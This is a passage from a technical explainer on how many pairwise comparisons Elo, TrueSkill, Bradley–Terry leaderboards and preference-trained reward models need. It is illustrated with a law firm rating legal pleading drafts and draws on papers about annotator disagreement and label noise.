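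New TrueSkill players start with a skill estimate of $\mu = 25$ and an uncertainty of $\sigma = 8.3$. After one match among eight newcomers, $\sigma$ falls to 4.9 for the players in the middle, who have both beaten someone and lost to someone, but only to 5.7 for the winner, because nobody beat them to show the upper limit of their skill. TrueSkill then adds a little uncertainty before each new game in case skills have changed. A firm that rates drafts could leave out that step because the drafts don't change, and the ratings would then settle.

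Microsoft Research publishes the minimum number of games that TrueSkill needs to identify a player's skill:

| Format | Games per player |
|---|---|
| Two players | 12 |
| Four players, every player for themselves | 5 |
| Eight players, every player for themselves | 3 |
| Two teams of four | 46 |
| Two teams of eight | 91 |

These numbers come from an idealised calculation based on the roughly $n \log_2 n$ bits needed to specify a ranking of $n$ players. A two-player game supplies at most one bit and counts as a game for both players, so each player needs at least $2\log_2 n$ games. For $n = 50$ this is 11.3, or 12 after rounding up, and the same $n$ reproduces the rest of the table. The 12 games are the 282 error-free comparisons for sorting 50 drafts, counted per draft. The calculation applies equally to Elo and Glicko, so it is not evidence that TrueSkill is faster.

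Microsoft Research says that the real number can be up to three times as high, or 36 games. Even that is too low for drafts of similar quality. At a 40% error rate, the earlier sorting formula gives about 12,000 comparisons for 50 drafts, with each draft appearing in about 480 of them on average.

### Language-model leaderboards

Developers began rating language models with Elo even though a given version of a model does not improve with practice. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 games between two models and replayed the same results in different orders. When the models were close, rankings from a single order were often unstable, especially with a large $K$. The noise formula predicts this. A model that wins 55% of games should lead by 35 points, but with $K = 16$ the typical error in the gap is 53 points, so the weaker model finishes ahead about a quarter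 of the time.

Boubdir and colleagues recommend averaging ratings over at least 100 orderings of the votes. This removes the noise due to order, but not the chance variation in the votes themselves. If the better model's true win rate is 51%, it will fail to win a majority of 1,000 votes about a quarter of the time, and reordering those votes cannot correct the result.

Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two anonymous models' answers, started with Elo in May 2023 and soon ran into the same instability. Its operators first averaged the ratings over 1,000 orderings of the votes. In December they switched to a batch Bradley–Terry fit, as they explain in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023). They had the whole history of votes and most of the models were fixed, so recent votes didn't need more weight. They computed new confidence intervals by repeating the fit on many random resamples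 of the votes. The ratings hardly changed, but the old intervals had been too wide because they included the noise from Elo's updates.

A batch fit still assumes that the voters and their questions stay the same. Two versions of GPT-4 differed by 49 points, and LMSYS could not tell at first whether the newer one was worse or whether the users and opponents had changed. *When Elo Lies* (2026) reports that in competitive programming, the order of submissions and the choice of contests can still drastically change a language model's Elo score.

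By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026), as the site is now called, had 9.2 million votes on 427 models. Each vote involves two models, so the average is about 43,000 votes per model. For fairly even matches, the Bradley–Terry model predicts a 95% interval of about $\pm 681/\sqrt{m}$ points after $m$ votes, and the published intervals follow this closely:

| Votes for the model | Predicted interval | Published interval |
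|---|---|---|
| 605 | ±28 | ±25 |
| 4,273 | ±10 | ±10 |
| 20,779 | ±5 | ±5 |
| 84,375 | ±2 | ±3 |

The model with 605 votes comes from a smaller Arena leaderboard, where votes are scarcer. Even the model with 84,375 votes could rank anywhere from third to eleventh on the Arena list, because its rivals have similar scores. In September 2026, the top two models were 2 points apart, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from a Chinese technology site. With that gap, the higher-rated model would be expected to win 50.3% of the time, and it would take about 80,000 direct votes between the two to determine which is better.

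### When preferences run in a circle

Collecting more votes doesn't help if the preferences don't fit a single scale. Suppose one lawyer ranks three drafts A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each lawyer is consistent, but a two-to-one majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three drafts the same score. It predicts 50% for every pair when the true figure is 67%. The fit also depends on how often the firm compares each pair. If 80% of the comparisons are between A and B and the rest are split evenly between the other two pairs, the best fit puts A about 98 points above B, with C halfway between. It then predicts that A beats C 57% of the time, although lawyers prefer C 67% of the time.

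Elo ratings still settle into a stable pattern in this situation, since Aldous's proof does not require the Bradley–Terry model to be true. To notice the problem, the firm would have to compare predicted and actual win rates for each pair. Rating systems that give each item several numbers can represent cycles, but they have more numbers to estimate.

An apparent cycle can come from ratings that have not settled. In one of Boubdir and colleagues' simulations, A beat B 75% of the time and B beat C 51% of the time, yet with $K = 1$ the average ratings put C above B. A single rating scale fits those win rates perfectly, so the wrong order probably arose because C had played only 1,000 games. With $K = 1$, the error takes about 700 games to fall to 37% of its initial value. With $K = 16$, the averaged ratings had the right order.

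### What carries over to reward models

The order of comparisons also matters for reward models, because they too learn by gradient steps. Developers usually shuffle the comparisons and shrink the step size during training, which reduces the influence of the last ones. A firm that later continues training on a new batch alone again gives the latest comparisons too much influence, which it can avoid by retraining on all its data.

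The firm can also estimate uncertainty the way leaderboards do, by resampling the data. A standard reward model gives each draft a single score with no confidence interval. If the firm trains several reward models on random resamples of the comparisons, it can see which scores depend heavily on the particular sample, though the method won't reveal a mistake that all the models share.

For a fixed list of systems, the firm should stop collecting comparisons when the intervals are narrow enough, not when one system first appears clearly ahead, because repeated checking gives a system many chances to lead by luck. Suppose the firm is choosing among ten drafting systems and wants to be 95% sure of ordering any given pair correctly when experts would split 60:40, a gap of 70 points. With balanced pairings, it needs about 120 comparisons per system, or 600 in all, since each comparison involves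 two systems.

This calculation does not work for a reward model, because existing ratings can't be used to predict the quality of a new draft. Elo would start the draft at 1500 and TrueSkill at 25, regardless of its text. The number of comparisons a reward model needs depends on how similar the new draft is to those already compared.

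## How many comparisons does it take to learn a scoring rule that covers unseen answers?

A reward model can score new drafts because it learns a rule that turns features of the text into a score. Suppose the law firm describes every pleading with $d$ numbers, such as its length and how many disputed points of evidence it answers. The simplest rule is a weighted sum,

$$r(x,y) = \theta_1\phi_1(x,y) + \dots + \theta_d\phi_d(x,y),$$

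where $\phi_j$ is a feature and $\theta_j$ its weight. If draft A answers two more disputed points than draft B, each point has a weight of 0.7 and the drafts are otherwise alike, the score gap is 1.4 and experts should choose A about 80% of the time. The same weight applies to drafts that nobody has compared. The firm therefore has $d$ weights to estimate, however many drafts the policy could write. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, trace this version of the Bradley–Terry model to 1973. It amounts to ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two drafts' features.

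### The price of a feature

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove how fast the weights become accurate. They measure the error in the predicted score gap, square it and average it over the pairs in the training data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the square root of that average is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}},$$

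where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $C$ is a fixed constant whose value they do not give. The result assumes that experts follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that both the features and the weights are bounded. (If some direction never varies in the data, a small extra term appears.)

The constant $\gamma$ is the value of $p(1-p)$ for the most one-sided pair that those bounds allow. It is 0.25 if every pair is evenly matched, 0.105 if score gaps can reach 2, and 0.0066 if they can reach 5. Because the guarantee depends on the square of $\gamma$, allowing gaps of 5 multiplies the number of comparisons it requires by about 1,400 relative to evenly matched pairs, even if such gaps are rare. Reducing the risk of failure from 5% to 0.1% increases the requirement only about as much as adding four features.

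The bound shows how the requirement grows but does not give a usable number. For that, the firm can use the standard large-sample formula for logistic regression, which puts the average squared error at $d/(n\,p(1-p))$, or $4d/n$ when pairs are nearly even:

| Typical error in a score gap | An even match could look like | Comparisons for $d = 20$ | Comparisons for $d = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
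| 0.4 | 60:40 | 500 | 25,000 |
| 0.2 | 55:45 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 52:48 | 8,000 | 400,000 |

Learning a scoring rule with fifty times as many features requires fifty times as many comparisons, and halving the error requires four times as many comparisons. These requirements are the same whether the policy can write a hundred different pleadings or a billion.

When developers collect rankings of several answers, as for InstructGPT, and split each one into pairs, the $n$ in Zhu and colleagues' guarantee is the number of rankings, not the number of pairs. The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers therefore count no more than a single pair. Fitting each ranking as a whole makes better use of the data. In simulations with three features, it gave a smaller error than splitting, and the advantage was larger for rankings of nine than for rankings of four.

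### Ordering a known list with very few questions

Features also reduce the number of comparisons needed to rank a fixed list. In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) place $n$ items at known positions in a $d$-dimensional space and assume that a judge ranks them by their distance from an unknown ideal point. These assumptions rule out most orders. By their counting formula, 50 drafts in two dimensions have only about 731,000 possible rankings, so 20 yes-or-no answers could in principle identify the right one. Sorting the same drafts without features takes about 282 comparisons.

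Their method adds the items one at a time, in random order, and asks the judge only about pairs whose order does not already follow from earlier answers. Once $k$ items are ranked, the chance that the judge must be asked about a given comparison with the next item is of order $d/k^2$. There are $k$ such comparisons, so the new item needs about $d/k$ questions. Summed over the whole list, the total is of order $d \log n$. In simulations with 100 items, the method never needed more than twice the theoretical minimum number of questions.

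Choosing the pairs at random loses most of the saving. For the 50 drafts in two dimensions, a random sample needs at least 867 of the 1,225 possible pairs to have even a 50% chance of determining the full order. The full order depends on the closest pairs, and a random sample is likely to miss some of them. Random pairs work well in the result for weighted sums because that result doesn't require a complete order, and a reward model can be useful even if it gets near-ties wrong.

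If repeated judgements are wrong independently with probability $p$, taking a majority vote on each question increases the total number of comparisons to the order of $d\log^2 n/(1-2p)^2$. If the judge repeats the same mistakes, a similar number of comparisons can still produce an approximate ranking.

The firm would also need to know every draft's position in advance, because it can learn only the lawyer's taste from the questions, not which features matter.

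### Why a good fit can produce a bad policy

Zhu and colleagues' error is an average over the training pairs, so it says little about features that those pairs rarely vary. They construct a small example in which this ruins the policy. With legal labels added to their numbers, there are four possible drafts:

| Draft | Invented precedent | Clear headings | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | −0.9 |
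| 2 | Yes | No | −1.0 |
| 3 | No | No | 0 |
| 4 | No | Yes | 0.1 |

The firm compares drafts 1 and 2 in 999 cases and drafts 2 and 3 in one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the expert in that single case has a 27% chance of picking draft 2, the one with the invented precedent. If so, the fitted model gives invented precedents a positive weight, because the only evidence about them is favourable. A policy that maximises the learned reward then writes draft 1 or 2, which is at least one point worse than draft 4.

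Held-out accuracy would barely reveal the problem, since 99.9% of similar test pairs would also compare drafts 1 and 2. More comparisons of those two drafts would not help. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss in this design stays above 0.1 no matter how large $n$ gets, and with many comparisons it is about 0.27.

They fix the problem with *pessimism*. The policy uses the lowest score for each draft that is still plausible given the data, instead of the best estimate. One comparison leaves the weight on invented precedents almost unknown, so drafts 1 and 2 receive a large deduction that does not shrink as the firm adds more comparisons between them. The weight on headings has a typical error of only about 0.06, so the pessimistic policy chooses draft 3 or 4 and loses at most 0.1. In simulations with between 10 and 500 comparisons, the ordinary policy stayed poor even as the fit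 improved, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrank towards zero.

In general, the pessimistic policy's loss is at most the earlier error bound multiplied by a coverage factor $\Lambda$, which is large when the best policy's answers have features that the training comparisons seldom vary. The data therefore need to cover those good answers, but not every bad answer the policy might write. Zhu and colleagues also prove that every method has a loss of at least order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ on some problem with the same coverage. If $\Lambda$ doubles, keeping the same loss guarantee takes four times as many comparisons.

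If a yes-or-no feature differs between the two answers in a share $q$ of nearly even pairs, independently of the other features, the typical error in its weight is about $2/\sqrt{nq}$. With 500 comparisons, the error is 0.09 for a feature that differs in every pair and 0.9 for one that differs in 1% of pairs, because only five comparisons give information about the rare feature's weight. Both features still contribute equally to the average squared error, since the larger error affects few pairs. Reducing the rare feature's error to 0.4 takes 2,500 comparisons if the firm keeps choosing pairs in the same way, or about 25 if it chooses only pairs that differ in that feature.

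Exact pessimism is impractical for large neural networks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual KL penalty serves a similar purpose by keeping the policy near answers that the data cover. That works only if the compared answers came from the starting policy or a similar one. If the firm's lawyers compared pleadings written by people, a policy can stay close to its starting point and still write drafts unlike those the reward model was trained on.

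Collecting new comparisons during training can improve coverage, but some methods collect uninformative ones. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, analyse an algorithm that favours answers whose advantage over a baseline is uncertain and draws both answers in each comparison from the current policy. In their example, one answer is good and two are equally bad. If the good answer is the baseline and has not yet been sampled, the policy favours the two bad ones, so the algorithm keeps comparing them with each other and gets no information about how either compares with the good one. With probability at least 16%, the policy remains far from optimal for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the range of rewards divided by the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$. When that ratio is 10, this takes about 11,000 comparisons.

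Always comparing new answers with ones from the starting policy can also fail. If the starting policy's answers are terrible, both good and mediocre answers beat them nearly every time, so the results hardly separate the two. Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous version. Their guarantee assumes that each answer has its own score, with no shared features, so it does not establish how many comparisons a text reward model would need.

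### Neural networks and the weaker goal of order

The theory for weighted sums applies to a reward model when developers keep the language model fixed and train only the final layer. In practice, they usually train the whole network, which also changes the features. Zhu and colleagues' bound for nonlinear rewards contains a term that remains even with unlimited data, and they leave open how to remove it.

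Sun and colleagues take a different approach. They assume that a fixed language model turns each prompt and answer into an *embedding*, a list of $d$ numbers, and that the true reward is some smooth function of it. They prove that a suitable neural network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss will eventually learn the right choice probabilities and score gaps, provided that training comes close enough to the best fit. Apart from logarithmic factors, their bound on the error in the probabilities falls in proportion to

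$$n^{-s/(s+d)},$$

where $s$ is larger for smoother rewards.

The bound shrinks very slowly with more comparisons when $d$ is large. With $s = 2$ and 20 dimensions, halving it takes 2,048 times as many comparisons. With 1,000 dimensions, it takes $2^{501}$ times as many, a number with 151 digits. For a weighted sum, the corresponding squared error halves when the data double. The theorem requires so much more data because it allows almost any smooth rule. Real reward models learn from far less, so the rules they need must be much simpler than the theorem allows. The theorem gives some assurance that the method works, but it doesn't help decide how many comparisons to collect.

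Developers may not need accurate probabilities, however. Correctly ordering answers by reward, which Sun and colleagues call *order consistency*, is enough for best-of-N, though not for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They note that predicting calibrated probabilities may be harder than predicting which answer wins, and show that a simple classifier trained to predict whether each answer won its comparison can supply a usable ordering.

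A reward model learns the order of two answers most easily when they differ clearly in quality. If its estimate of the gap between two drafts' scores is typically off by 0.4, it misorders drafts with a true gap of 1 less than 1% of the time, but drafts with a true gap of 0.2 about 31% of the time. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove a general version of this. Their bound on the loss from choosing worse answers is tighter when the better answer's chance of winning a comparison is well away from 50%, and this improvement does not depend on the learning method.

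Sun and colleagues also try to infer a reward model's agreement with the true order from its agreement with noisy annotators, but their guarantee is too weak for most human data. Even under the most favourable assumptions, their theorem guarantees that the model orders at least half of all pairs correctly only if it matches about 98.4% of the annotators' choices. The error rate in Huang and colleagues' legal data was estimated earlier at about 11%, so even a perfect reward model would match only about 89% of individual choices, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. The underlying idea is still sound, because the ordering that best predicts experts' choices is the true one as long as they pick the better draft more than half the time.

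### How many features are left after pretraining?

The final layer of a small language model may have about 2,000 inputs, which would imply 50,000 comparisons for a typical error of 0.4. But many of those inputs may hardly vary among pleadings, or may vary together. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) shows that the number of comparisons needed depends on the number of independent directions in which the compared answers differ, not on the total number of inputs. If the 2,000 inputs always vary together in 20 patterns, the firm has only 20 weights to learn.

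Directions that vary only slightly count in part. When training penalises large weights, the *effective dimension* is

$$d_{\mathrm{eff}} = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{s_j}{s_j + \lambda},$$

where $s_j$ is the average squared difference between compared drafts in direction $j$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model has 1,000 features, but the drafts differ substantially in 20 directions ($s_j = 1$) and only slightly in the other 980 ($s_j = 0.0001$). With $\lambda = 0.01$, the effective dimension is about 30. By the earlier formula, a typical error of 0.4 would then take about 750 comparisons instead of 25,000, before counting any error from the penalty itself.

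That extra error can be serious because the penalty reduces the data needed by largely ignoring the 980 directions that vary little, and one of them might distinguish a pleading that cites article 133 from one that cites article 233. A low effective dimension helps only if the directions that vary most are also the ones that lawyers care about.

Yao and colleagues study another case that needs less data, in which only $k$ of the $d$ features affect experts' choices but nobody knows which. The average squared error of the best possible method then falls from order $d/n$ to order $k\log(d/k)/n$. With $k = 20$ and $d = 1{,}000$, the numerator falls from 1,000 to 78. Learning the scoring rule without knowing which 20 features matter therefore takes about four times as much data as it would if they were known, but still far less than estimating all 1,000 weights.

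The guarantee's explicit constants are again too large for planning. With score gaps of at most 1, guaranteeing a typical error of 0.2 in this example requires about 2.6 million comparisons. The large-sample formula gives an estimate of only 100,000, even for fitting all 1,000 weights without exploiting sparsity. The best method is also too slow to run on long feature lists. Penalising the sum of the absolute weights is a practical substitute that comes close to the same rate if the features do not overlap too much.

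Yao and colleagues tested this penalty on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model with 2,048 final features. They kept the network fixed and trained only the last layer on two general preference datasets. The penalty raised accuracy by at least 3% at every data size. On one dataset, the trained layer used roughly 90 features (about 4.5%) with 800 comparisons and roughly 150 (about 7.5%) with 3,200. When they trained the whole network, the penalty raised accuracy by only 0.9%.

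These results support the idea that a pretrained model leaves much less to learn than its size suggests. They don't show that human preferences depend on 90 features. The researchers weakened the penalty as the data grew, which by itself lets in more features, so the count partly reflects their settings. They also didn't compare a specialised field with a broad one, and pretrained features that work well for judging general helpfulness might work badly for judging answers about Chinese sentencing law.

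### When the representation lacks the criterion

All these results assume that the features contain whatever determines the experts' choices. If the features record how many precedents a pleading cites but not whether they are real, two drafts that differ only in whether their precedents are real get the same score. The reward model then predicts that experts will choose each draft 50% of the time, even if they prefer the one with real precedents 95% of the time, and more comparisons will not correct this error.

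The missing criterion usually correlates with something in the model's input. If careful lawyers write longer pleadings and also check their precedents, the model may learn to reward length. This can improve accuracy on ordinary pairs, but a policy can then gain reward by writing longer pleadings without checking any precedents. More comparisons of the same kind would only make the estimate of the misleading weight on length more precise.

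Jamieson and Nowak's test on 100 sounds offers some evidence of this limit in real data. They used people's similarity judgements to place the sounds in two or three dimensions. Even with all the judgements, the positions contradicted 23% of the pairwise orderings in two dimensions and 21% in three. Their method for choosing questions used fewer than a fifth of the pairs and had error rates of 31% and 29%. Asking about every remaining pair could therefore have lowered the error rate by only about eight percentage points. Some of the other errors came from inconsistent judges and some from the representation, but the experiment cannot separate them.

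To recover a missing criterion, the firm has to change the features. It can train the whole network, start from a language model with more legal knowledge, or have experts write the criterion into a rubric. Training the whole network still requires comparisons in which the criterion varies, because otherwise the model gets no training signal for representing it.

### What narrowness buys

According to the theory, a narrow field needs fewer comparisons if its answers differ in fewer directions. The number needed is roughly proportional to the effective dimension, so a field with an effective dimension of 30 needs about a tenth as many comparisons as one with 300 for the same average error. But a field with few kinds of prompts may still have a high effective dimension, because its drafts may differ in hundreds of ways that matter to a court.

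Agreement among experts helps the firm learn the order of drafts, because clear preferences are easier to get right, but it helps less with learning the size of the gaps between their scores. If lawyers choose A over B 99% of the time, each comparison provides only 4% as much information about the gap as it would if they were evenly split. A field with strong shared standards may therefore need little data for best-of-N, which uses only the order, and considerably more for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which also depends on the gaps.

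A narrow-domain reward model needs just as many examples of each rare but serious error as a broader one. Before buying more comparisons, the firm could list the criteria its lawyers consider essential and count how many existing pairs differ on each. A criterion that varies in only five of 10,000 pairs is still poorly measured.

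## What do annotator disagreement and a small test set do to the numbers?

Experts often disagree about which of two answers is better. This disagreement increases the number of comparisons a reward model needs. It also lowers the model's measured accuracy, because the test labels contain errors too. A small test set adds uncertainty to that measurement, often more than the difference in accuracy between two competing reward models.

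### How often experts agree

For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues asked 16 people with at least a master's degree to compare long research reports. At least three of them judged each of 5,651 pairs. Two annotators picked the same report 71.4% of the time, and all the annotators who judged a pair agreed on 57.8% of pairs. The team had kept only the two best reports for each question, so these pairs were harder to judge than random ones.

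Other datasets vary widely around that figure. Repeat judgements matched about 80% of the time in Huang and colleagues' Chinese legal data. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, cite rates of 76% for summaries and 73% for general instructions. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, used peer reviews of 26,731 conference submissions and found that two sets of reviewers put a pair of papers in the same order only 61.0% of the time. (Different people may have scored the two papers, which makes agreement lower than in a direct comparison.)

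People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, and ten of them repeated 75 judgements three days later. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

A high agreement rate can mean little if one label is very common. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, four language-model judges agreed 84.3% of the time on whether the retrieved sources supported an answer's claims. But 86% of the answers received the label "fully supported", and two judges who each gave that label to a random 86% of answers would agree at least 74% of the time. Comparisons largely avoid this problem, because chance agreement is 50% when the order of the two answers is random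 and ties are not allowed.

### Mistakes, near-ties and different standards

A lawyer who overlooks an invented precedent has made a random error, and a few more votes on the same pair will probably correct it. If two pleadings are almost equally good, votes will split however carefully the lawyers read, but choosing the wrong one does little harm. Lawyers may also apply different standards. If one always prefers exhaustive pleadings and another short ones, extra votes only measure how common each preference is.

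Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, read samples of disagreements from two general datasets to find their causes. Differences over length played a part in 38% of cases in one dataset and 44% in the other. Ambiguous prompts played a part in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement reflects personal preference, not annotators' mistakes. But standard reward models predicted about as strong a preference on pairs that divided the annotators as on pairs where they agreed.

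Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, studied a dataset in which two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair. When the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the groups still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. These reversals could reflect different standards, but independent random errors at a rate of about 18% would produce as many.

A firm can reduce differences in annotators' standards before it collects labels. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short sequences of moves in a driving game. Training them to apply a particular standard, or just rewording the question, brought their choices closer to that standard, though the effect of training did not always carry over to a new task. In *EditScore* (2025), two experts discussed each set of edited images, which raised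 the rate of full agreement by 12%. But if one expert defers to the other, their agreement is no longer independent evidence that the label is right.

The answer scale also matters. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, contrasts a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without one, which forces annotators to choose even when two answers are nearly tied. But annotators call ties at very different rates. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgement, individual rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and the annotators who called more ties tended to agree less with the consensus. So the firm should tell its lawyers when to call a tie.

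Asking annotators to explain their choices is a weak check on mistakes. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) showed 50 online participants the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, then asked them to justify the choice. They noticed the switch in only 9% of 200 trials. Lawyers might notice more often with pleadings they know well.

### What wrong labels cost

Suppose that each label has the same probability $e$ of being flipped, whatever the pair. If experts would prefer draft A with probability $p$, the recorded labels favour it with probability

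$$p' = (1-e)p + e(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

If each judgement is flipped with probability $e$, the expected vote on a pair is only $1-2e$ times as far from an even split. The number of judgements needed to settle the pair depends on the inverse square of that distance, so flips multiply the number needed by about $1/(1-2e)^2$. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014) use a general learning bound that contains the same factor in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*.

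The firm can estimate this factor from its agreement rate. Two experts who err independently agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is $A = (1-e)^2 + e^2$. Rearranging gives $(1-2e)^2 = 2A - 1$, and the data requirement grows by a factor of $1/(2A-1)$:

| Agreement | Where it occurred | Implied flip rate | Comparisons needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
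| 80% | Chinese legal answers (Huang and colleagues) | 11% | 1.7 times |
| 71.4% | Research reports (Lv and colleagues) | 17% | 2.3 times |
| 68% | Same person, three days later (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 20% | 2.8 times |
| 61% | Conference reviews (Bao and colleagues) | 27% | 4.5 times |

These factors are probably too high for a Bradley–Terry reward model, because they treat all disagreement as random flips. The model already accounts for experts splitting on near-ties, and the earlier estimates of data needs include that randomness, so only errors beyond it should count. Real flips are also more likely on some pairs than others, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets their probability depend on the content and on how the two answers relate. For estimating score gaps, a 10% flip rate multiplies the comparisons needed by 1.6 for nearly even pairs but by about 4 for clear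 pairs that experts would split 95:5.

Flips also make the fitted gaps too small. With a 10% flip rate, an 80:20 preference looks like 74:26, and the estimated gap falls from 1.39 to 1.05. The order of the drafts is still right, so the bias matters for reinforcement learning but not for best-of-N. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction for a known flip rate. If $\mathcal{L}(A,B)$ is the loss when the label favours A, training replaces it with

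$$\frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(A,B) - e\,\mathcal{L}(B,A)}{1-2e}.$$

On average, this equals the loss on clean labels, so it removes the bias, but it cannot restore the lost information. At $e = 0.5$ the labels are pure noise and the denominator is zero.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Shen and colleagues deliberately flipped 30% of the training labels in four general datasets and trained reward models from four language models. The reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. By the formula, 100,000 comparisons with 30% flips carry about as much information as 16,000 clean ones. The two results are compatible if accuracy rises slowly with more data, since losing most of a large dataset then lowers accuracy by only a few points. A firm with 1,000 comparisons and the same share of flips would have the equivalent of only about 160 clean ones.

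The flips reduced the score gaps more than the accuracy, so the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, as the formula implies. Wu saw the same pattern after training on 160,800 comparisons. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the accuracy of the smaller model, which has 86 million parameters, by 0.9 points. Its average score gap fell by half when 16% of the labels were flipped, and that of a model with 2 billion parameters fell by half at 33%.

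Wu also reversed every label among the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, which nearly destroyed the signal, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. The experiment probably exaggerates the harm from near-ties, because real experts would split on them instead of choosing the worse answer every time.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half the training labels with random ones lowered accuracy on RewardBench, a public test set for reward models, from 84.3% to 75.7%. If the labels had only two possible values, this would amount to flipping a quarter of them, since a random label would match the original half the time.

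Some experiments flip more labels than the annotator disagreement they simulate would imply. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, flipped 25% of labels to imitate annotators who disagree about 25% of the time. But if two annotators err independently, 25% disagreement implies a flip rate of only 15%. A 25% flip rate corresponds to 62.5% agreement, near the bottom of the 60–75% range they cite. Noise at that level did affect best-of-N results. Cautiously combining five reward models improved the final result over a single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and by about 75% with noisy ones.

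*RLTHF* (2025) flipped the 20–25% of human labels that conflicted with a reward model's predictions, and the resulting policy improved more than one trained on the original labels. Many of the flipped labels were probably wrong, but flipping them also made the data more consistent and therefore easier to learn from.

### A second opinion or a new pair?

When a test set will decide which of two models is better, labeling new pairs is usually more useful than adding labels to existing ones. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that, with a large enough budget, one label on each of many items beats a majority vote on fewer items. Suppose each label is right 80% of the time. A majority of three is then right 89.6% of the time, which raises the advantage over chance from 30 points to 39.6, a factor of 1.32. Information grows with the square of that factor, so three labels on one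 pair are worth about 1.7 single-label pairs, while three labels on three different pairs are worth 3.

This calculation assumes that the expert's judgement is the only cost of a new pair. The firm may also have to pay for assembling a case file and producing two drafts. With labels that are 80% accurate, three votes per pair become the better choice once that preparation costs more than about 1.7 times as much as one judgement.

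Whether to label each training example once or several times depends on the learning algorithm. Lin and colleagues simulated a budget of 500 labels, each 75% accurate, on data with 50 features. Logistic regression did best with one label per example, while more flexible methods such as decision trees did better with repeat labels because these methods tended to memorise labelling errors. The advantage of repeat labels shrank as the budget grew, and in a similar test with decision trees, single labels began to do better at around 60,000 labels.

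A reward model with a frozen network and one trained layer closely resembles logistic regression, so it should benefit more from new pairs than from extra votes on existing ones. A fully trained network is more flexible, but Dorner and Hardt cite evidence that new examples also help more when developers fine-tune language models on realistically noisy labels. If the firm collects several votes on a pair, it should generally train on each vote separately, because a majority label treats a 3–2 split the same as a unanimous vote.

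The firm may also have to choose between a few expert labels and many cheap ones. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) priced good labels at $1 and weak labels from a small language model at 10 cents. Buying only weak labels worked best with budgets up to $64, while buying only good ones was better above $1,024. These thresholds depend on the prices and the task, but they suggest that cheap labels help most when the firm could otherwise afford only a few dozen comparisons.

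Some repeat labels are worth buying in any case, because the firm cannot estimate its flip rate without them. It needs more than a few, because a small sample gives only a rough estimate. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 75 repeats gave an agreement rate of 68%, plus or minus 11 points, which is consistent with a flip rate anywhere from 12% to 31%.

### The ceiling on measured accuracy

A reward model matches a test label when both are right or both are wrong. If the model's true accuracy is $a$ and label errors are independent of the model's errors, its measured accuracy is

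$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

If a model's true accuracy is $a = 0.9$ and the label error rate is $e = 0.25$, its measured accuracy is $0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.70$. Even a perfect model would score only 75% on these labels. Recovering the true accuracy from the measured one requires a good estimate of $e$. A measured 70% implies a true accuracy of 90% if 25% of the labels are wrong, but only 79% if 15% are.

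The formula fails if the model and the test annotators make the same mistakes. When both favour longer pleadings, for example, measured accuracy rises without an improvement in quality. The choice of annotators can also favour some models. Jha found that three language-model judges matched the crowdworkers' majority 4 to 7 points more often than they matched the experts' majority.

The agreement rate between experts is a minimum for the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy, because a model can match a single expert more often than two experts match each other. If experts would split 80:20 on a pair, a model that always picks the favourite matches a single expert 80% of the time. Two experts match each other only 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$), because each sometimes picks the less popular answer. Developers sometimes treat the agreement rate as the ceiling itself, as Lv and colleagues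 do when they call their 71.4% a practical upper bound.

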